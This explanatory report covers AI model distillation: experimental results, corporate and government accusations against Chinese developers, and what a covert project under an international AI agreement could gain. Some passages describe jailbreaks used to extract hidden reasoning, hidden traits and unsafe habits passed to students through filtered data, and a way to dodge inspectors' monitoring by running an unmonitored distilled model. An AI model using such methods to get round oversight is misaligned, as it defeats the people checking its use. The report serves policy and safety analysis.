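The averages roughly doubled, but individual gains range from 54 points to below zero. Unlike in 2023, more data kept helping, at least when the recipe also improved. Four successive 7-billion-parameter student models from the OpenThoughts line of work scored 14.3, 29.3, 60.7 and 69.0 on AIME 2024 as the datasets grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million.

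Both projects found that the strongest model wasn't the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, than from DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher on the tests. Raoof and colleagues trained five 8-billion-parameter students, each on 10,000 records from a different teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five teachers on the tests, but its student averaged 11.9 percent. The students of the other four, all open-weight models, averaged between 16.5 and 18.6 percent.

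The cause is unclear. The capacity gap might explain some of it. The student may also have had less to learn from in the records from GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's API hides the reasoning. If so, the poor result would mostly reflect what OpenAI withholds, and would be weak evidence of how well its model could teach.

Lambert concludes that the newest closed models may matter less for distillation than people assume, because the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model and open-weight models may be easier to distill from. He expects the newest closed models to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data and the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even then, the developer still has much of the training to do, and Lambert thinks distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance as developers spend more on reinforcement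 learning.

### What holds a student back

Increasing a student model's size helps most when the student is small. With the same data from R1, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 26.6 points on AIME 2024, going to 14 billion added 14.2 more, and going to 32 billion added only 2.9, by which point the student scored close to R1.

The quality of a student's base model can matter more than its size. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student had twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student, but scored lower on AIME and higher on graduate-level science. A covert project that starts from a weak base can't count on a strong teacher to make up for it.

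Task coverage may be harder to fix. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of obtaining tasks for an agent, using the same teacher and 10,000 examples each time. The student's score on a set of 100 software bugs ranged from 0 to about 32 percent. The student got better at tasks that resembled its training data. Training on the source that was best for fixing bugs gave a score of 6.4 percent on command-line tasks, while training on questions from a forum for computer users gave 10.9 percent on command-line tasks but only 13.3 percent on bugs.

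Collecting more answers to the same questions helps only up to a point. For the agents, progress stalled between about 32,000 and 100,000 examples when the researchers only had the teacher repeat existing tasks. It resumed when they used a model to rewrite one set of 997 problems into more than 21,000 variants. This is useful to a distiller because the variants contained no new underlying problems.

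Students also inherit errors and biases from their teachers. The usual remedy is to discard wrong answers, but Guha and colleagues tried many filters and none improved their students significantly. Perhaps reasoning that ends in a wrong answer still contains enough good steps to be useful. Choosing better questions helped more. Training may also teach a student to guess when its teacher knows things it doesn't, because the student learns to state facts with the teacher's confidence but without the underlying knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues interpreted some of their results this way.

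### Passing the teacher

A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. To do better, the student needs something that the teacher's average answer doesn't contain.

Training only on a teacher's correct answers is one way a student could surpass it. R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but 90.0 percent at least once in 64 attempts. A dataset of only the successful attempts would include solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong, and a student might learn to solve those more reliably than R1 does. DeepSeek's fine-tuning on filtered answers and other data raised the AIME score from 74.0 to 78.1 between two intermediate versions of R1. The other data may account for some of that gain, and answer filtering had weak results in OpenThoughts, so the benefit of selection is uncertain.

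A distiller can also get better answers from the teacher by prompting it more carefully. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft team used elaborate prompts to make a 405-billion-parameter Llama model reason step by step, then trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to give the resulting answers in response to short, plain prompts. On some datasets, the students were at least as accurate as the teacher was without worked examples in its prompt. These were particular tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller models had become better overall.

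Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula can't account for this because its shortfall term is always positive.

Reinforcement learning offers the clearest way past the teacher, whose ability then sets no upper limit. Raoof and colleagues tested the combination with an 8-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | Average of three agent tests |
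|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6 |
| Distillation only | 15.1 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing on its own, but added 6.6 points once distillation had given the model some initial skill. On a broader set of seven tests, training on 10,000 distilled examples followed by practice on 5,000 tasks gave an average score of 27.9, about the same as the 27.4 from training on 100,000 distilled examples. The practice took about 46 hours on 24 Nvidia A100 chips. The experiment compared the agent with other versions of itself, not with its teacher, GLM-4.7, so it shows that a student can keep improving after distillation, but not that it can overtake a frontier model.

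### Safeguards

Safety training can carry over to a student. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students gave less toxic answers when trained on more ChatGPT data, because the students learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. But if a distiller deletes the refusals, or collects only solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the student has few examples of safe behavior to imitate.

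Some safeguards are separate from the model. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time by itself, but only 4.3 percent when a separate risk-control system screened the exchange. A student trained on R1's text doesn't come with such a system, so its owner would have to build one.

### Traits hidden in the data

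Students can also acquire traits that have no visible connection to their training data, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. After removing replies that contained anything but numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asked about its favorite animal. In one version, training on numbers from a teacher told it loved wolves raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent.

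The effect was fragile. It almost vanished, falling to 12.9 percent, when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. It also depended on LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when that addition was of medium size, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

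Later findings partly conflict with this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model even when they trained all its weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that the effect is typically absent when all weights are trained, but that penalties restricting how the model changes can produce it, and that more data strengthens it. A covert project with a large dataset could therefore be more exposed than the small experiments suggest.

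A student picks up its teacher's preference much more often when the two models are related. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison model that had no biased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from different model families, it happened in 14 percent of runs, and the median increase in those was 2.5 points.

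*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activations. Shifting a model in that direction makes it better at predicting the teacher's text, even text unrelated to the trait, so training on the text tends to produce the same shift in the student. Much of the direction is specific to one model, so the shift helps less with predicting text from a different model.

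A covert project would usually use a different base model from its teacher, which should weaken such transfer. But it would also train on ordinary language, which can convey more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences transferred between model families through filtered text.

Unsafe traits can transfer too. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes agents trained on runs from a teacher with an unsafe habit. The researchers kept only safe runs and removed telltale keywords. In one case, the habit was a preference for starting with chmod, a command that changes who may read or alter a file. The students acquired this preference despite the filtering.

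## Distillation between rival companies so far

Researchers can measure the effect of distillation by training one model with a teacher and another without, but nobody outside the companies can do this with a commercial model. The public evidence on distillation between competitors consists of accusations by American companies and agencies, a few replies from China, and papers in which Chinese researchers describe distilling American models. These sources leave little doubt that companies distill their competitors' models on a large scale, but they contain much less evidence about how much the copiers gain.

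### OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and people at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained it partly on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after R1 came out and investigated with Microsoft, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke publicly of "substantial evidence" but didn't publish any.

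OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used jailbreaks to get reasoning traces that the API normally hides, according to Interconnects. DeepSeek has said that its V3 model learned from naturally occurring text on the web and that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Aaj TV's *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*. This statement does not rule out that V3 learned from ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and the statement does not cover the later training that taught R1 to reason.

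On February 12, 2026, OpenAI made more specific claims in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions and disguising where their requests came from, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. These claims do not cover how much data the employees obtained or how much it improved DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond.

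Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. But external data can come from many places, so this doesn't show that the data came from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct the 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

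In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

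| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Tokens, in billions, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 |
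| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | 288–720 |

The last column extends an assumption that Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made for Moonshot and MiniMax. He estimated their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he considers enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens. He expects that DeepSeek's share had a negligible effect on its next model.

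Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, information attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Some of the requests were for new reinforcement learning tasks rather than answers, which fits Lambert's view that good tasks are hard to find. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers.

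Anthropic watched the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the newest model to be a better teacher, even though the strongest model often wasn't a better teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments.

Outsiders can't check these counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, totals Anthropic's figures at at least 44.8 million exchanges and treats them as unverified allegations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China. Still, its accusations are specific enough that it would be embarrassing for the company if they were wrong.

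Even a correct count would include some exchanges that no student model trained on. Resellers mix traffic from different customers, and MiniMax's engineers reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyze the company's own software.

### Chinese military and academic research

In April 2026 the White House also accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was on par with Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately attributed its performance to distillation.

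That month, the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of dozens of Chinese papers. In one paper, researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. In another, members of a military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarized computer code almost as well. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases with military links, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

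The papers matter here because they show state institutions, as well as companies, distilling American models, and a covert project would probably have state backing. They provide little evidence about frontier models, though, because the students in these examples are mostly small models for narrow jobs, and the teachers date from 2023 and 2024. Cheung attributes this to a publication delay of one to two years and regards the papers as a lower bound on current work.

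Some of his evidence is also weaker than it looks. He presents one paper as an attempt to hide distillation, but its title is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. The paper uses distillation as a tool for that attack.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies claim that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

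| Company | Period | What the agencies claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Took reasoning, writing, legal and agent data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Took reasoning and coding data from Claude and Gemini for M2 |
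| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agent skills of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale doesn't prove it, because billions of tokens is not a remarkable amount. The public OpenThoughts 3 dataset alone has about 10 billion, and pre-training uses trillions. The agencies may still be right, since a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training.

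Some of the details can't be correct as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but both teachers still came out after the period the agencies give. The list of teachers for Moonshot's models includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use, so distilling from it wouldn't have been unauthorized. The agencies may have good evidence that they haven't published, but the public document is too unreliable to settle disputed points.

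The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing is tight. Freifeld reports that the Fable models were Anthropic's latest on June 12, when the Commerce Department restricted them and Anthropic disabled access worldwide. K3 came out in July, so Moonshot probably had only weeks to use Fable's answers. That would be enough time for some fine-tuning but not for pre-training.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the final training run, according to DeepSeek's technical report. But at $10 to $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of teacher text would cost only $10,000 to $25,000, which would hardly change the total. If distillation made DeepSeek's training cheap, it was because the company did not have to pay to create equally good data itself.

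The agencies' only claim about Beijing's role is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, but the Chinese government did. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice, including among American companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's AI progress to technological self-reliance. Defending distillation in general doesn't answer the accusation, which is about using it against the owner's terms and through disguised access.

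### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Unlike the American accusations, this evidence comes largely from the people doing the distilling. It shows that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

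In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several agents on a programming problem. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

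A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an expensive answer and then reuse it in training. The Shanghai researchers warned, however, that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In the terms used earlier, they worried that distillation would raise a project's level but slow its own pace.

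These openly published examples involve thousands of answers, not millions of exchanges. They support the claim that distillation from American models is routine in China, but they don't confirm the large campaigns that Anthropic describes. Reuters also found no written government instructions for companies to distill American models. Beijing promotes distillation in general, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories.

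### How far apart the models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. SCSP estimated from an Epoch chart that the best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023, about 3 points ahead when R1 appeared in January 2025, and about 9 points ahead that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap represents roughly four months of progress.

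The American lead has grown since then. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, 16 points above K3. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. It may overstate the distance between the two countries' newest models, because it compares a November model with a July one. But Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

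The gap was smallest in January 2025 and had roughly tripled by November, even though the agencies' own timeline shows more companies starting to distill that year. That is hard to reconcile with distillation being the main cause of convergence. But distillation could still have had a large effect, because the gap might have grown even more without it.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Others who regard distillation as a serious problem claim less. According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it part of the reason. SCSP acknowledges real engineering gains in China and says that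 benchmarks alone can't separate them from the effects of distillation. Cheung calls distillation essential in his summary but writes in his conclusion that its role is not decisive.

None of these claims includes an estimate in index points or months. The best evidence for a large effect is probably the companies' own behavior. If Anthropic's count is roughly right, Alibaba's operators went to considerable trouble to obtain tens of millions of answers in about six weeks, so they presumably thought the answers were worth having. The experiments described earlier also show large gains for students that start out weak in some area, and Lambert agrees that distillation can help a developer catch up in such areas.

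Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese companies achieve in the later stages of training, mainly because reinforcement learning plays a growing role. Using a teacher model's answers to improve a student model is also a research problem in itself, since some teachers unexpectedly make their students worse. In Interconnects, he argues that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation.

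Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026 and came away thinking that distillation is mainly a way to make up for a shortage of data. American developers pay specialist vendors millions of dollars for work by programmers, consultants and other experts. Xu found no comparable industry in China, and one team told him that the local vendors it had tried were unreliable. He argues that the shortage is worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses.

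Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, which apparently became public after Xu wrote his essay, made this explanation less convincing. The largest reported campaign came from a company he had expected to need distillation less. He had allowed for this possibility, and a rich company may distill simply because it is cheap. But the case suggests that data from shopping or delivery businesses is a poor substitute for a frontier model's answers about software engineering.

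Xu thinks losing access would be a temporary setback, because hiring people to produce data is much easier than building advanced chip-making machines. That seems plausible, but he doesn't estimate how long the setback would last. If building a data industry took a year, the companies would survive but could fall far behind.

Other causes of Chinese AI progress are easier to see than distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples from a teacher model, is one sign of original research. Lambert thinks that Chinese and American companies have similar access to talent, and that China's published research shows excellent reinforcement learning systems.

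The Chinese companies are mostly at a disadvantage in computing power, and the two sides disagree about how this interacts with distillation. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. Fine-tuning needs only a modest amount of computing power. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens would take about 50,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on a hundred H100 chips. The reinforcement learning that follows can take far more, so a chip shortage hurts a company at that stage whether or not it has distilled.

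Recent delays are the closest thing to a test. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of a model called GLM-5.5, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

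If the source is right, losing a teacher model significantly delays a company's work. But we can't tell from one person's account how much of Z.AI's delay came from the safeguards, and new American limits on computing threatened to push the release back further. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that same month, building on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. So the company seems able to make progress without distillation, though more slowly.

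### Why outsiders can't measure the share

To measure distillation's contribution, someone would have to train the same model again without the teacher's text. Only the developer could do that, and it would have little reason to publish the result. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, but not a list of the training data. Outsiders can see how well Kimi K3 performs, but they can't tell how many of its training examples came from Claude, human experts or earlier Kimi models.

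People sometimes treat a model's account of its own identity as evidence of distillation. Cheung reports that a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get several Chinese models to describe themselves. Qwen-Max's answers identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. Distillation could cause such answers, but so could ordinary web pages, because people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online and a model trained on them may learn the chatbot's name. The same problem affects DeepSeek's statement about V3, since a developer can train on OpenAI's text unintentionally.

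American and Chinese developers have borrowed from each other. Many early Chinese models used Meta's openly released Llama as a starting point, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers have more recently built products on Chinese open models. China's Commerce Ministry claims that many American companies have also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The OpenThoughts projects openly distilled Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Z.AI's GLM-4.7.

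A developer can acquire some of Claude's abilities without sending Claude a request. If Moonshot trains Kimi on Claude's answers and releases the weights, another company can distill Kimi. Anthropic would see only the first transfer in its logs, and the second company could truthfully say it had never used Claude.

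## What a covert project would gain

A covert project needs chips, a base model, training data and practice tasks, research methods, and people or AI systems to do the research. Distillation mainly supplies training data. It also saves some computation, and it can give the project an AI researcher that nobody outside the project can monitor. The project still has to get most of its chips and methods elsewhere.

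| Input | What distillation provides | What the project still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Worked answers up to about the teacher's level, and some new tasks | Practice environments, and data on anything the teacher can't do |
| Base model | Some extra text for pre-training | An open-weight model, or a pre-training run of its own |
| Methods | Very little | Leaks, published research or its own experiments |
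| Research labor | A student model that can do part of the work | Skilled people who can keep a secret |
| Chips | Savings on making data and on early practice | Chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and running its models |

### Data, methods and people

According to Toner, distillation matters mainly for training data. A commercial follower can also pay programmers and scientists to write examples. Hiring them is riskier for a covert project, because any contractor might wonder what the work is for, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. A model's answers are therefore probably worth more to a covert project than to a company. A state could also steal data. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers, and Toner thinks much of it would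 probably be useful for training advanced models.

A covert project would most likely download an open-weight model to use as its base. It would then start from the level of the best open release, and it would keep its copy even if the developer later withdrew the model. CNAS points out that a teacher's text can also be used in pre-training, but pre-training takes trillions of tokens, and a distiller could obtain only a small fraction of that.

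A teacher's answers show what its developer achieved but little about the methods behind it. A covert project could work out some methods itself with very few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on scale. The project would need far more chips to learn which of its ideas work in large models.

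Skilled researchers are scarce as well. Scher thinks it's reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. He informally expects that if an agreement made such research a crime, worldwide effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. A government could order its researchers to join a secret project, but any of them could expose it.

AI systems could do some of this work. Scher notes that automating forbidden research in secret would take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. A second use of distillation is to get such weights without stealing them. Under an agreement, inspectors might scan requests to declared models for signs of forbidden research, so a covert project couldn't safely ask a rival's model to plan its experiments. It could instead ask that model ordinary questions about programming and mathematics,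 train a student on the answers, and run the student on hidden chips to plan the experiments. The student would be weaker than its teacher because of the transfer gap, but inspectors wouldn't see its work.

Distillation saves less on chips than the low cost of a fine-tuning run suggests, because AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Z.AI, which have far fewer chips than the American leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A covert project with free training data would still have to run its own experiments.

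### The covert project in Plan A

The most detailed public estimates for a covert project come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both sides can inspect. They gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and hold off superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says that people worldwide can use the permitted models. A covert project can therefore distill from a more capable model each time the ceiling rises.

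In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, but China cheats when it has reason to. The supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts hiding chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that, if both sides act competently, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

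In one branch of the story, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world has about 200 million H100e at that point, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The covert project has 0.25 percent of the world's capacity, and about one H100e for every 200 used for research elsewhere.

*Introducing Plan A* calculates that even with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader of the scenario found this baffling, since the agreement's restrictions take full effect in early 2030 and, by the reader's account, an open race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little of it.

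It is unclear how much distillation the estimate allows for. The reply discusses compute and leaked algorithms, but not training on the answers of deployed models. Such training could make a large difference, because the scenario's defenses against theft don't stop answers from leaving the data centers. *Introducing Plan A* describes network connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, but they must still carry the model's answers to its users.

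With a good supply of answers, the covert project might stay fairly close to the ceiling until 2035. Above the ceiling it would have no teacher model and would have to do the remaining research with its own chips. It might also struggle to keep those chips running. Another reader suggested that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that takes more than a decade would have to replace its hardware at least once, after the agreement had cut off the supply of chips.

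The danger of a small lead also depends on what AI everyone else has. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, presumably because the declared projects would have strong models and vastly more chips. It is less confident of this if governments instead dismantle the chip supply chain and stop AI development altogether. By 2040, a covert project of the same size might then have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while no one else had anything comparable.

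The electricity supply might reveal such a project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would draw about 650. Performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips four years newer could do the same work on roughly 100 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a government could produce the power covertly. But the site would still be unusually large. By one estimate from 2023, only about 500 data centers in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts.

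### How this compares with chip smuggling

Smugglers have already moved a similar amount of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

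Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. It added up the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, using indictments and press investigations, and then allowed for undetected cases. It also estimated sales in China's gray market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The alleged diversions alone come to almost 300,000 H100e. About 141,000 of those come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware.

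These figures make it plausible that a state could divert 500,000 H100e, but a covert project would face a harder task than the smugglers did. The smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, while a covert project would have to concentrate its chips at a few sites and run them unnoticed for years. Smugglers also had to deceive only people outside China, because selling the chips is legal inside it, whereas under Plan A inspectors would trace chips through the manufacturers' customer records.

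The same 660,000 H100e would also be a much smaller share of the world's total by then, about 0.3 percent of the scenario's 200 million.

### Making up for missing chips

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Such a company can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the company more than it helps the leaders.

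Invention is the only one of these that could put a follower ahead, and Epoch AI thinks it probably favors the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Anthropic similarly says Chinese developers have world-class researchers but too little compute to keep up.

Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also copy followers, and they keep advancing during the months a follower needs to train a new model. During a pause, the declared projects would stop advancing, so a covert project could take a year to copy a method without falling further behind.

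Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of these approaches, though the evidence on how much compute it saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. This gap suggests that neither test is a good guide to overall ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

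For a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute, a fivefold saving would shrink the gap to a factor of two. The covert project in Plan A is much further behind. If a declared company had a tenth of the world's research chips, it would have 20 times as many as the covert project, and a fivefold saving would shrink that gap to a factor of four.

This saving applies only to abilities that some teacher already has, so above the ceiling the shortage of chips would slow the project as much as it would without distillation. The project wouldn't be racing anyone there, though, as long as the declared projects kept to the agreement. The shortage would determine how long the project took, and therefore how long the other side had to find it.

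### Why asking questions is risky

A project that sends millions of requests to a rival's model leaves evidence with the model's owner. CNAS groups this evidence into four kinds: what the customer asks for, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Resellers can disguise much of this evidence, but not the requests themselves, because the model has to receive them to answer. Hundreds of thousands of similar requests for worked solutions, or for grades on another model's attempts, don't look like ordinary use.

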